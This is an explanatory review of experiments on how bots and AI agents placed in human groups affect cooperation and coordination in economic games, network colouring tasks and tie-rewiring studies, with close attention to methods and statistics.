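# How AI Agents Placed in Human Groups Change the Way People Cooperate

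## The games, the norms they measure and how bots enter them

Experiments on human–AI cooperation add bots, which are players controlled by software, to games that people play for real money. Sociologists, economists, psychologists and computer scientists run these experiments to find out how people treat bots and whether their presence changes how people treat each other. The software can be one fixed rule or a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. A group that contains both humans and bots is a hybrid group. The network studies of 2017 and 2020 used bots with very simple rules; by 2025 and 2026 researchers were also using language models.

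Behavioural economists ran these games with only human players for decades before adding bots, so researchers know roughly how often people cooperate with an anonymous stranger and can look for changes when bots join.

### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing each other's choice. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran this game and two similar ones online, paying two US cents per point. The payoff table lists the participant's points first and the partner's second.

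| Game | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the participant defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 20, 100 | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 100, 100 | 0, 50 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma earns 30 points more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 30 points each instead of the 70 each they would have earned by cooperating. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) give a traffic version in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. Two cars meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, both get through. A driver who expects the other to slow down can keep going at full speed, but if both do, both have to brake and stop.

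Chicken differs in one respect. Against a partner who defects, it pays to give way, because 20 points beat none.

When the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma many times, each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. The best-known rule for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. Experimenters favour it because it needs only a few lines of code and people quickly learn to cooperate with it.

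The trust game has the same temptation but splits it between two roles. The first player can end the game, which leaves both with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. A first player who cares only about money should hand over the decision if he thinks the chance of a fair response is above about 43%. The second player faces no uncertainty, so her choice is a cleaner measure of how she treats someone who has already cooperated.

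A coordination game has several outcomes in which no player gains by changing their choice alone, and the players have to settle on the same one. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a philosopher's book on social norms, counts traffic rules among the conventions that solve such games, because people may prefer one solution but most want to do what the others do. The Stag Hunt in the table is a coordination game with some risk. A player does best to cooperate if they think their partner is more than 50% likely to do so, and otherwise to defect. Betraying a cooperative partner is never profitable, since it cuts a player's own earnings from 100 to 50. If people cooperate less with a machine in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the Stag Hunt, greed is a better explanation than a general unwillingness to work with machines.

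The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Every player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. With an endowment *E*, a multiplier *m*, *n* players and contributions *g*, player *i* earns

*E* − *gᵢ* + *m* × (*g₁* + *g₂* + … + *gₙ*) / *n*

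Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one bot in each group and gave each player 100 tokens to start the round. Contributions to the pot were multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among the four players. Each token contributed therefore returns 0.375 tokens to every player, so the giver loses 0.625 tokens while the group gains half a token. If all four give everything, each ends the round with 150 tokens; if nobody gives, each keeps 100. Free riding, which means taking the benefit of others' contributions while contributing little or nothing, pays best. A lone player who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends with 212.5 tokens, and the others end with 112.5. Any multiplier above 1 and below the number of players produces the same conflict between individual and group interest.

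Under this formula, a bot in a hybrid group that gives its whole endowment adds 37.5 tokens to each human's earnings, whether that human gives everything or nothing. Each token a human gives still reduces their own earnings by 0.625 tokens. So within a single round, a purely selfish person has no reason to give more or less because of the bot. If people do react to it, the cause must be something else, such as a sense of fairness, a hope of influencing later rounds or a norm.

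### Cooperation norms

Bicchieri explains norms through expectations and preferences. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others will do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. People follow a norm because they prefer to conform, provided that enough others do. In a public goods game, a cooperation norm is therefore a shared expectation about how much people contribute and how much they ought to contribute.

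Neither common behaviour nor private conviction is enough to identify a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, as Bicchieri points out, but they would do so whatever they expected of their neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) separates what a person believes ought to be done from what the person thinks others believe ought to be done, and notes that often only the second belief affects behaviour. It also describes a norm that affected people although nobody could see them obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik, a people in Uganda, hunted alone so that no one would be there to claim a share. Avoiding the norm of sharing in this way makes sense only if it still influenced them.

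To find out whether a bot has changed a norm, researchers therefore have to ask people questions as well as count tokens. Mutzner and colleagues asked participants how much they believed the others had contributed and how much they thought one should contribute, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants also rated how socially appropriate it was to give 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 tokens.

Bicchieri's account also suggests why a single player who ignores the norm might matter. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game are mixed-motive games, in which interests conflict but joint gains are possible. In her view, a norm turns such a game into a coordination game, because people who expect each other to cooperate, and prefer to cooperate if others do, mainly need to keep their expectations aligned. Someone who finds that others are not following the norm goes back to playing the original game selfishly.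 On this view, a free-riding bot could do much more harm than withholding its own tokens, because people who notice it may stop cooperating too. Whether this happens has to be tested in experiments, and could well depend on whether people count a bot among the players they expect to follow the norm.

### Conditional cooperation and the usual decline

Conditional cooperation means contributing more when others contribute more. The classic measurement is in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), which had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Students filled in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. The throw of a die then made the table binding for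 one member of each group, so every entry could cost real money. They played only once, which removed any motive to build a reputation.

A selfish player should write 21 zeros, and 13 of the 44 did. Half of the students, 22, gave more as the others gave more. Only four of those matched the others exactly, and the rest mostly gave somewhat less. Six students had "hump-shaped" tables: their contributions rose until the others gave about 10 tokens, then fell as the others gave more. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2009 repetition in Russia that found a comparable share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of the remaining types. The share of conditional cooperators therefore seems fairly well established, but the mix of other types is much less certain.

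The students with hump-shaped tables gave less when others were generous, even though no bots were involved. A person who gives less when grouped with a generous bot is therefore not necessarily reacting to the fact that it is a bot. None of the 44 students gave everything regardless of what the others did, so a bot that always gives everything adds a kind of player that a human group may lack.

In repeated games among humans, contributions usually start at a moderate level and then fall. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran six sessions of ten rounds with 140 students, reshuffled the groups after every round, and saw contributions fall in all six. An earlier experiment by the economist James Andreoni had found that cooperation recovers when the experimenter restarts the game, which would not be expected if contributions fell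 because people had learned that free riding pays. Fischbacher and Gächter had also collected contribution tables from the same students and their beliefs in each round, and could combine the two to predict what each student would give. They traced the decline to imperfect matching. People want to give a bit less than the others, so when they see the resulting total, they lower their expectations and then give a bit less than that.

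If everybody gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, for example, an average contribution of 50 tokens in round 1 falls to 40 in round 2, 32 in round 3 and about 7 in round 10, even with no free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations confirm that contributions can decline without free riders. Falling contributions in a hybrid group are therefore not evidence that the bot reduced cooperation, because they would probably have fallen without it. A comparison group without a bot is needed to measure how much they would have fallen.

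### Separating the label from the behaviour

When participants play with a human, they may respond both to knowing that their partner is human and to how the partner behaves. A bot lets the experimenter separate these effects. Participants are given a label for each player, "human" or "AI", which may not match what the player is. The experimenter can change either the bot's label or its behaviour while keeping the other the same.

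In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had over 4,000 Americans play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Half of the participants were told that the partner was a bot and half that it was another participant, which gave eight conditions. Every partner in this phase was actually a program. Real people would have played differently from the program, so the researchers could not have told whether participants were responding to the label or to the play. A later phase tested for spillover to a new human partner.

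This is why so many of these experiments involve deception. Changing the label while keeping the behaviour fixed means telling some people that software is a person. Changing a bot's behaviour requires no lie, since the experimenter can truthfully say that the partner is a bot without revealing its strategy. Harrell and Traeger explained the deception to participants afterwards and based their bonuses only on rounds with real partners. Participants may also not believe what they are told. In the study by Mutzner and colleagues, 44 of the 236 participants (18.6%) said, when asked, that they had doubted the description of their group. Such doubts weaken the comparison, because someone who thinks the "human" is a bot is in effect in the other condition.

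Researchers can avoid deceiving participants, at least in games with a single move. In their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues first recorded how often humans cooperated with each other. They then programmed the AI to cooperate at the same rates, so that the two kinds of partner behaved alike on average, and truthfully told participants whether they faced a human or the AI. Copying human behavior this way is much harder in a ten-round game, because the AI would have to respond to moves that the original human never saw.

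Even a well-controlled label can lead participants to make other assumptions about their partner, and the most awkward ones concern money. A human partner keeps what she earns, but participants may not know who gets a bot's earnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2025), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found drastic differences in what happened to the machine's earnings and in what participants learned about it. They then varied this themselves with 1,198 people, using tasks that included the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another who has no say. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page, people were almost twice as willing to share with a machine when a human received its payoff as when they had no information about the payoff. Harrell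 and Traeger's participants heard nothing about the bot's earnings. Some of what looks like coldness towards machines may therefore be a reasonable guess that the money benefits nobody, and results from studies with different payment rules are hard to compare.

### Four ways to respond to a bot

When a bot joins a group, people might respond with exploitation, imitation, compensation or indifference. Exploitation is defecting against a partner they expect to cooperate. Imitation is moving their own behaviour towards the bot's, and compensation is moving it the other way, for example giving less because the bot gives more. Indifference is behaving as they would have without the bot.

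These are easy to confuse in the data. A person who defects against a bot may be exploiting it, or may distrust it and expect it to defect first. The choice is identical, so the experimenter has to ask what the person expected, as Karpus and colleagues did in 2021 for all their one-move games. Giving less beside a generous bot could be exploitation or compensation. A selfish bot helps to tell them apart, because someone who compensates will give more to make up for the bot's low contributions, while an exploiter has no reason to. Someone who imitates would give more beside the generous bot and less beside the selfish one. In a repeated game, imitation can be impossible to distinguish from ordinary conditional cooperation.

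Indifference is the hardest to establish. A person can be indifferent to the label, the behaviour or both, and an experiment may find no significant difference just because it was too small. Researchers can address this by choosing the smallest effect they would care about and testing whether the data rule out anything larger. Mutzner and colleagues chose five tokens out of 100 and could rule out a larger effect of the label on average contributions. But an average can hide opposite reactions. If half a group imitates the bot and the other half compensates for it, the mean may not change, which is a real possibility given how differently those 44 students in Zurich filled in their tables.

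Many of these studies report their results as odds ratios. The odds of cooperating are the chance that a person cooperates divided by the chance that she does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference and a value below 1 means less cooperation in the first condition. Harrell and Traeger's odds ratio of 0.35 for partners labeled as bots would correspond to a drop in the cooperation rate from 60% (odds of 1.5) to about 34% (odds of 0.525). Multiplying 60% by 0.35 would wrongly give 21%, because the ratio applies to the odds and not to the rate.

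## Slightly random bots in a colour coordination game

People who all want the same outcome can act sensibly and still get stuck if each sees only a few of the others. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether bots could help such groups. Their bots followed a simple rule, and the most helpful ones broke it about a tenth of the time.

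In the game, each player occupies one position in a network and picks a colour. The group succeeds when no two linked players have the same colour. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) point out in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* that timetabling has the same structure, because classes that share a classroom need different hours.

### How a group gets stuck

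With two colours, the smallest network that can get stuck has six players arranged in a bowtie. C and D are linked to each other, C is also linked to A and B, and D is also linked to E and F. Suppose C and D are green and the other four are orange. The only conflict is between C and D. If C switched to orange, it would clash with A and B instead, raising the number of conflicts from one to two. D is in the same position. The other four have no conflicts, so they have no reason to switch.

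The conflict would disappear if C, E and F were green and A, B and D were orange. Getting there takes several changes, but no single change from the current colours improves things. Mathematicians call this a local minimum. A mistake by E can get the group out of it.

| Move | A, B | C | D | E | F | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | orange | green | green | orange | orange | 1 |
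| E picks green at random | orange | green | green | green | orange | 2 |
| D now does better with orange | orange | green | orange | green | orange | 1 |
| F switches to avoid D | orange | green | orange | green | green | 0 |

This works only if D reacts before E corrects the mistake. Otherwise E goes back to orange and the group has to wait for another mistake.

Jones and colleagues checked every combination of starting colours and order of moves in the bowtie. Players who always make the locally best choice get stuck with probability 29/120, or about 24%. If each player has probability *ρ* of being one who sometimes chooses at random, the group stays stuck only when none of the six is such a player, so the probability falls to about 29/120 × (1 − *ρ*)⁶. For *ρ* = 15%, which matches three bots among 20 players, the chance of getting stuck is 9%. If players chose at random only when they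 were in conflict themselves, only C or D could free the group, and the chance would be 17%.

In a network that needs three colours, only a larger structure can get permanently stuck, but the difficulty is similar. A player whose neighbours are green, orange and purple has a conflict whatever colour they choose, so someone else has to change colour first.

Groups can get stuck because each player sees only part of the network. In *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, Jones and Winkeler (2026) study the opposite task, in which all players must agree on one colour, and prove that a group cannot get stuck in this way if every player is linked to every other. Similarly, in a laboratory experiment in *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025), people with shared goals agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local links, where small groups kept wrong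 beliefs.

### The experiment

Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people online and ran 230 sessions, each with a new network of 20 positions. Players had five minutes and could switch between green, orange and purple at any time, but they saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours. Everyone received $2 for taking part, plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank over time and fell to zero if the group failed. Three colours were enough to solve every network, but some had only six solutions and others had thousands.

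In 180 sessions, bots took three of the 20 positions, and nobody told the 17 people about them. Each bot made a decision every 1.5 seconds, roughly a human's reaction time. It switched to the colour that was least common among its neighbours, or kept its colour if that was already the best choice. Depending on the condition, it instead picked a colour at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, which the researchers call noise. The bots occupied the three positions with the most links (central), the three with the fewest (peripheral) or three random ones.

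That makes nine conditions of 20 sessions each. The table gives the number of games that groups solved and the median time. A median of 300 seconds means that at least half the groups ran out of time.

| Position of bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12 of 20, 170.6 s | 17 of 20, 103.1 s | 10 of 20, 298.1 s |
| Random | 9 of 20, 300 s | 11 of 20, 269.1 s | 10 of 20, 297.3 s |
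| Peripheral | 10 of 20, 267.2 s | 13 of 20, 159.3 s | 14 of 20, 70.6 s |

Without bots, groups solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Central bots with 10% noise cut that median by more than half. Central bots without noise did not do as well, which suggests that the improvement didn't come only from replacing people in the best-connected positions. The benefit was largest in networks with few solutions, but this finding is less certain because it rests on a three-way interaction in a statistical model of 180 sessions.

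In another 20 sessions, the researchers fixed the colours of the three central positions to match a known solution. Groups solved 18 of these games, with a median time of 133.1 seconds, not significantly different from the result with 10% noise. Fixing the colours requires someone to know the whole network and a solution to it, whereas the noisy bots needed only their neighbours' colours. In simulations, fixing three colours at random made the network unsolvable 62% of the time.

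### How noise changed the way people played

People make useful mistakes even without bots. In the 30 human-only games, groups did best when their three best-connected players made choices that added conflicts at 2% to 10% of their opportunities. Groups in which these players did this less or more often solved fewer games.

Bots changed how often people made such choices. Central bots without noise made people more rigid, and conflicts that no single player could fix lasted longer. With 30% noise, even people at the edge of the network became more erratic, and the total number of conflicts rose. With 10% noise, well-connected people became more erratic while peripheral people became steadier. The groups then had fewer conflicts overall and spent less time in conflicts that no single player could fix. Both improvements also appeared on links between two humans who had no link to a bot, so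 the bots' effect extended beyond conflicts around their own positions.

Each additional neighbour that was a 10%-noise bot raised a person's odds of making a locally wrong choice by about 20%. People may have been imitating the bots, but there are other possible explanations. A person might respond to a bot's random colour just as the bot changes back, which would be recorded as an error. People might also have been trying to help. One participant who knew which neighbours were bots described continually changing colour so that the bots could find one that suited their other neighbours.

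The noisier the bots had been, the less satisfied people said they were with their neighbours after the game. They preferred bots with no noise to bots with 10% noise, even though the 10% bots did the most to raise their bonus. A designer who chose between these bots using user ratings would have picked the less helpful one.

Shirado and Christakis also had a further 340 people play on the same 20 networks with central 10%-noise bots, each marked with a "B" on the screen. The typical game took 153.4 seconds, against 103.1 when people did not know about the bots, but the difference was not significant. The researchers concluded that the bots help even when people know about them. They may well be right, since 153.4 seconds is still well below the 232.4 of the human-only groups. But disclosure made games an estimated 50% longer, and with only 20 sessions in each condition, the experiment could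 easily have missed a real slowdown.

### How far to trust the result

Only one of the nine bot conditions differed significantly from the human-only games. If bots had no effect, nine independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive 37% of the time. To guard against this, the researchers first tested the hypothesis that all the conditions were the same, and rejected it (p = 0.024). For the successful condition, p was between 0.005 and 0.031 depending on the method. A strict correction for nine comparisons requires p to be below about 0.0056, and most of those values are higher.

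The evidence is also stronger for speed than for success. The researchers chose the number of sessions to detect a 30-percentage-point difference in the share of games solved, but the observed difference was 18 points (17 of 20, or 85%, against 20 of 30, or 67%). Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.2 for this difference.

The median times are also unreliable. Peripheral bots with 30% noise had the lowest median, 70.6 seconds, but six of those 20 groups never finished, and the condition did not differ significantly from the human-only games. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, says that noisier or more peripheral bots did not help, but it would be safer to say that 20 sessions per condition were too few to tell. Overall, groups with bots solved a smaller share of games, 106 of 180 (59%) across all nine conditions, compared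 with 67% for groups without bots.

The result is more believable because it fits prior theory. Adding some randomness is a standard way to get a search out of a local minimum, but too much stops it from settling, and a bot with more links can influence more people. The simulations by Jones and colleagues support the general idea but not 10% as a general setting. Random choices like those the bots made were a hindrance when the simulated agents had about 20 neighbours each, but helped when they had about two, which is closer to the average of 3.7 in the human-only networks.

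No direct replication with human players seems to have been published, which is a pity for a result that rests on 20 sessions.

### Later experiments with other tasks

The closest extension, from the same laboratory, is *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024). In this study, 1,875 people in groups of 15 searched for a hidden target among 20,000 nouns, earning more points the closer a guess was in meaning to the target. Two bots passed their neighbours' guesses between distant parts of the network, following one of three rules. They chose a guess at random, the guess least like the others, or the guess most like the others. None of the three rules improved performance overall. Bots that passed on the most typical guess helped only in the easier versions of the task, whereas the 2017 bots had helped most in the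 harder networks. The results are compatible, because relaying typical guesses filters out noise and the 2017 bots added it, but they give little support to the idea that some randomness generally helps groups.

A different problem with language models is that they resemble each other. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, paired people and language-model agents at random for 40 rounds to describe the same abstract shape, and measured how similar the group's final descriptions were. Human-only groups scored 0.695. The score was 8% higher when agents made up an eighth of the group, 23% lower when they made up a third and 14.5% lower when they made up half. At three quarters it recovered to 0.725, but by then the groups had adopted the agents' wording. Human-led groups settled on words like "rabbit", and agent-led groups on words like "triangle"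 and "asymmetrical".

The agents began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. When Chen and colleagues prompted the agents in the one-third condition to stick more firmly to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6%. The noise-free bots in the 2017 experiment were also rigid, and they prolonged conflicts that nobody could fix alone. The benefit from a small share of agents is the least certain finding in Chen and colleagues' study, because that condition had only three agents.

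*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that groups of people and Gemini 2.5 agents found high-value solutions faster than all-human or all-AI groups, and that both the people and the agents behaved differently in mixed groups. The tasks are also getting richer. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) had criticised earlier studies, including the colour game, because almost all of them used simple tasks with solutions fixed in advance.

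### Coordination without sacrifice

In the colour game, everyone's bonus depended on how quickly the group finished, so nobody could gain by letting the others down. A player who briefly took a wrong colour lost no more than the rest of the group. The game therefore cannot show whether people would exploit a helpful bot or free ride on it.

In *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, a commentary published alongside the experiment, Gächter (2017) suggests adding rewards for local success, which people in supply chains and large organisations often have. Such rewards might make players unwilling to give up a choice that suits them locally, much as a hunter in the Stag Hunt may prefer a guaranteed rabbit to a share in an uncertain stag. The 10% bots might then do much less good, because their disruption would reduce their neighbours' rewards.

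Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, use "cooperation" for any action that supports a joint outcome, including coordination towards a shared goal. In that sense, the bots helped people cooperate. In 2020, Shirado and Christakis used a public goods game to study the separate question of whether bots can make people more willing to bear a cost for others.

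## Bots that suggest which ties to make or break

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested whether bots could help people in a public goods game cut ties with neighbours who didn't cooperate.

The experiment had 1,024 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and divided into 64 groups of 16. Each group formed a random network with about 30% of the possible ties, so a typical person had four or five human neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, everyone chose whether to cooperate, which cost $0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour $0.10, or to defect, which cost nothing and gave nothing. Participants had to make the same choice towards all their neighbours, and they didn't know when the game would end.

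A person with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, gets 30 cents from them. She keeps all of it if she defects and 5 cents if she cooperates. But if everyone cooperates, a person with five neighbours earns 25 cents a round, and if everyone defects, no one earns anything.

After each round, people saw what their neighbours had done. The software then picked 5% of all pairs of people at random, about six pairs. One member of each pair learned how the other had just behaved and could end their tie, or start one if they had none, without the other's consent.

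### Six versions of the game

One version had no bots. In the other five, 16 bots joined the network, each tied to a different person, and nobody told the players the bots were there. Four of the five kinds of bot cooperated in every round, and the fifth played tit-for-tat. Three of the cooperating kinds also gave their human neighbour one extra offer per round to change a tie with another person, which the neighbour could decline. These offers raised the share of pairs that could change from 5% to 16%.

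The last column of the table shows the change in the odds of cooperating, based on the trends that Shirado and Christakis estimated from all rounds. They do not report starting or final percentages for the two kinds of bot that made no offers.

| Bots | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 30 | Change in odds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 36.4% | −13% |
| Always cooperate | – | – | −11% |
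| Tit-for-tat | – | – | −12% |
| Offer a random change | 67.2% | 68.1% | −4% |
| Offer a new tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% | −12% |
| Offer to cut a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% | +9% |

Only the bots that suggested cutting ties with defectors produced an upward trend in cooperation. Suggesting new ties to cooperators left cooperation at about the level it would have reached without bots.

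### Why a good example was not enough

The bots' own cooperation hardly affected anyone. Tit-for-tat works between two players because a person who defects soon loses the partner's cooperation. In this network, a person who defected lost only the bot's 10 cents in the next round, but saved the 27 cents it cost to cooperate with an average of 5.4 neighbours, including the bot. On its own, a tit-for-tat bot makes cooperation profitable only for someone who has no other neighbours. An always-cooperating bot gives people no incentive to cooperate, since they receive its 10 cents whatever they do.

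In a simulation, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had two programs learn a repeated prisoner's dilemma by trial and error. When one was instead fixed to play tit-for-tat, the other could learn to cooperate even if neither could cut the tie. When one was fixed to always cooperate, the other learned to exploit it unless both could cut the tie in every round.

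For larger networks, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, derive the share of tit-for-tat-like bots needed before cooperation has the advantage. If cooperating costs *c* per neighbour and gives each neighbour *b*, and everyone has *k* neighbours, the share is

(*k* × *c*/*b* − 1) / (*k* − 1)

With the 2020 payoffs and five neighbours, the formula gives 37.5%. In the experiment, a bot made up less than a fifth of the average person's neighbours. The more general version of the formula has no solution for bots that always cooperate. A defector gains as much from them as a cooperator does and also avoids the cost of cooperating, so adding more of these bots never helps. In this model, people copy better-paid neighbours on a fixed network, and real people may well change their minds differently. But the model suggests that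 the tit-for-tat bots failed partly because there were too few of them.

People respond to the examples around them, but the effect doesn't spread far. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed artificial players who gave everything or nothing in networks of 24, so that almost everyone had one as a neighbour. People gave more beside a generous player and, just as readily, less beside a selfish one. A generous player benefited only its direct neighbours. In the 2020 experiment, the problem was probably that each person also had four or five human neighbours, many of whom were defecting. Reach was not the problem, because every person had a bot next to them.

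### Why cutting ties worked

Shirado and Christakis found that people were more likely to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbours cooperated, and less likely when they had more neighbours in total. The second effect makes financial sense, because each extra neighbour adds 5 cents to the cost of cooperating. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* also gives a psychological reason, which is that people in larger groups feel their contribution makes less difference.

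Take someone with six neighbours, three of whom cooperate.

| Change | Neighbours | Cooperating neighbours | Share cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Cuts a tie to a defector | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Gains a cooperator | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Gains a defector | 7 | 3 | 43% |

Cutting a tie to a defector makes a person more likely to cooperate, because it raises the share of their neighbours who cooperate and leaves them with fewer neighbours. Gaining a cooperator raises both the share and the number of neighbours, and in the estimates these effects roughly cancel out. Gaining a defector makes a person less likely to cooperate, because it lowers the share and raises the number. So when a bot introduced a defector to a cooperator, the introduction did little to make the defector cooperate and made the cooperator more likely to stop.

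The cutting bots made their offer to everyone, including defectors. A defector who dropped other defectors ended up in a smaller, more cooperative neighbourhood and became more likely to start cooperating. Over time, cooperators clustered together and came to earn more than defectors, which didn't happen in any other version.

The estimates come from people who were changing their own networks, so they may partly reflect reverse causation, with cooperative people keeping cooperative neighbours. Controlling for a person's previous choice weakens the estimates only a little, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out reverse causation.

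How often people can change ties also matters. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment, without bots, in which cooperation fell when 10% of pairs could change per round and held steady when 30% could. In the 2020 study, bots offering random changes raised the share of pairs that could change to 16% and roughly stopped the decline, so some of the cutting bots' success probably came from giving people more chances to change ties. That can't be the whole explanation, because the bots that offered ties to cooperators gave people just as many chances, and those groups ended at 31.7% cooperation.

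### How firm the result is

Each version had only eight groups. The groups with cutting bots started lowest, at 60.4%, but this was chance, since the bots had made no offers before the first choice. Across all 48 groups in the six versions, the average starting rate was 68.2% with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so an average of eight groups will typically differ from it by four or five points. Measured from 68.2%, the rise to 79.4% in the groups with cutting bots is 11 points instead of 19.

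A low start makes a rise easier to get, but it can't explain why these groups finished 43 points above those without bots. The claim that the bots prevented a decline is therefore much safer than the paper's bolder claim that they raised cooperation above the level at which people begin. A test that treats each group as one observation gives p = 0.020 for the rise. The paper reports a smaller p-value, below 0.001, for the upward trend. It comes from a model of individual decisions that lets groups start at different levels but assumes the same trend for all groups with the same kind of bot. That assumption may make the trend look more certain than data from eight groups can justify.

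The share of people who cooperate also doesn't reflect how many ties they have. A cooperator creates a net gain of 5 cents for each neighbour, so a group with fewer ties produces less even if everyone cooperates. If the average person went from four ties to three, the share of cooperators would have to rise from 60% to 80% to keep the group's total gain the same. The cutting bots reduced the number of ties at first, but people then formed new ones, and by the last round the number no longer differed significantly from that in groups without bots. A shorter game, or one with fewer chances to find new partners, could end before the group has replaced the ties it lost.

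### Disclosed bots and a single bot

In eight more sessions, all with the cutting bots, Shirado and Christakis told 128 people which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. They report that disclosure did not undermine the effect, but they published the result only as a graph, without percentages or a test of the difference between disclosed and hidden bots. With eight sessions, they would have noticed if the effect had collapsed, but they could easily have missed a moderate drop. *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset* (Shirado, 2020) makes the raw data for every session public, so anyone can calculate the difference.

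Disclosure may matter less here than in a game against a bot. A person who accepts an offer to drop a defector can see for herself how the defector behaved, so she does not have to trust the bot, and she does not have to feel any obligation to it.

A final eight sessions, again with 128 people, had one bot with five ties, about as many as the average person. It followed a longer rule:

- If a neighbour had defected, the bot left and linked itself to a randomly chosen cooperator.
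- If a neighbour had cooperated but was tied to a defector, the bot offered to cut that tie.
- If a neighbour had cooperated and so had everyone around them, the bot offered a tie to another cooperator.

Cooperation was higher than in the groups without bots (p < 0.001), though the paper again shows the rates only in a graph. By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's offers were introductions to cooperators, a kind of offer that had failed when bots made it from the start. Introducing two cooperators to each other does no harm. The bot gradually moved to the edge of the network because by then people were keeping up cooperation mostly by themselves.

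This experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Its comparison groups were the eight bot-free sessions from the earlier experiment. The bot also did three things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Finally, the bot needed information about who had cooperated elsewhere in the network, which ordinary players couldn't see.

### A planner that keeps defectors connected

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, a Google DeepMind study, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-written rule with a learned one. They kept the same payoffs and groups of 16 but ran 15 rounds. Their program was a planner that did not play the game itself. It saw the whole network and everyone's last choice, and suggested ties for people to make or break.

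McKee and colleagues trained the planner by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, over up to 50 million simulated rounds. The simulated players decided whether to cooperate based on how many neighbours they had and the number and share of those who cooperated, the same three quantities Shirado and Christakis had used to explain people's choices. McKee and colleagues then tested the planner on 208 people in 13 groups and compared it with three simpler planners in another 35 groups.

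| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random suggestions | 13 | 57.0% |
| Fixed rule that clusters cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The learned planner almost always suggested making ties between two cooperators and cutting ties between two defectors. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions to connect with cooperators in each of the first four rounds and 0.9 in each of the last four, while suggestions to cut ties between cooperators and defectors became more common. Cooperators formed a densely connected core, and defectors tended to sit at the edge of the network with only a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

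To test whether this pattern was enough to explain the success, McKee and colleagues turned it into a simple rule. For example, the rule's chance of suggesting that a cooperator and a defector break their tie rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the rule worked about as well as the neural network. They also tested whether people just needed more ties. Cooperation fell under a planner that produced a similar number of ties regardless of anyone's choices, and it fell faster under one that connected people as much as possible.

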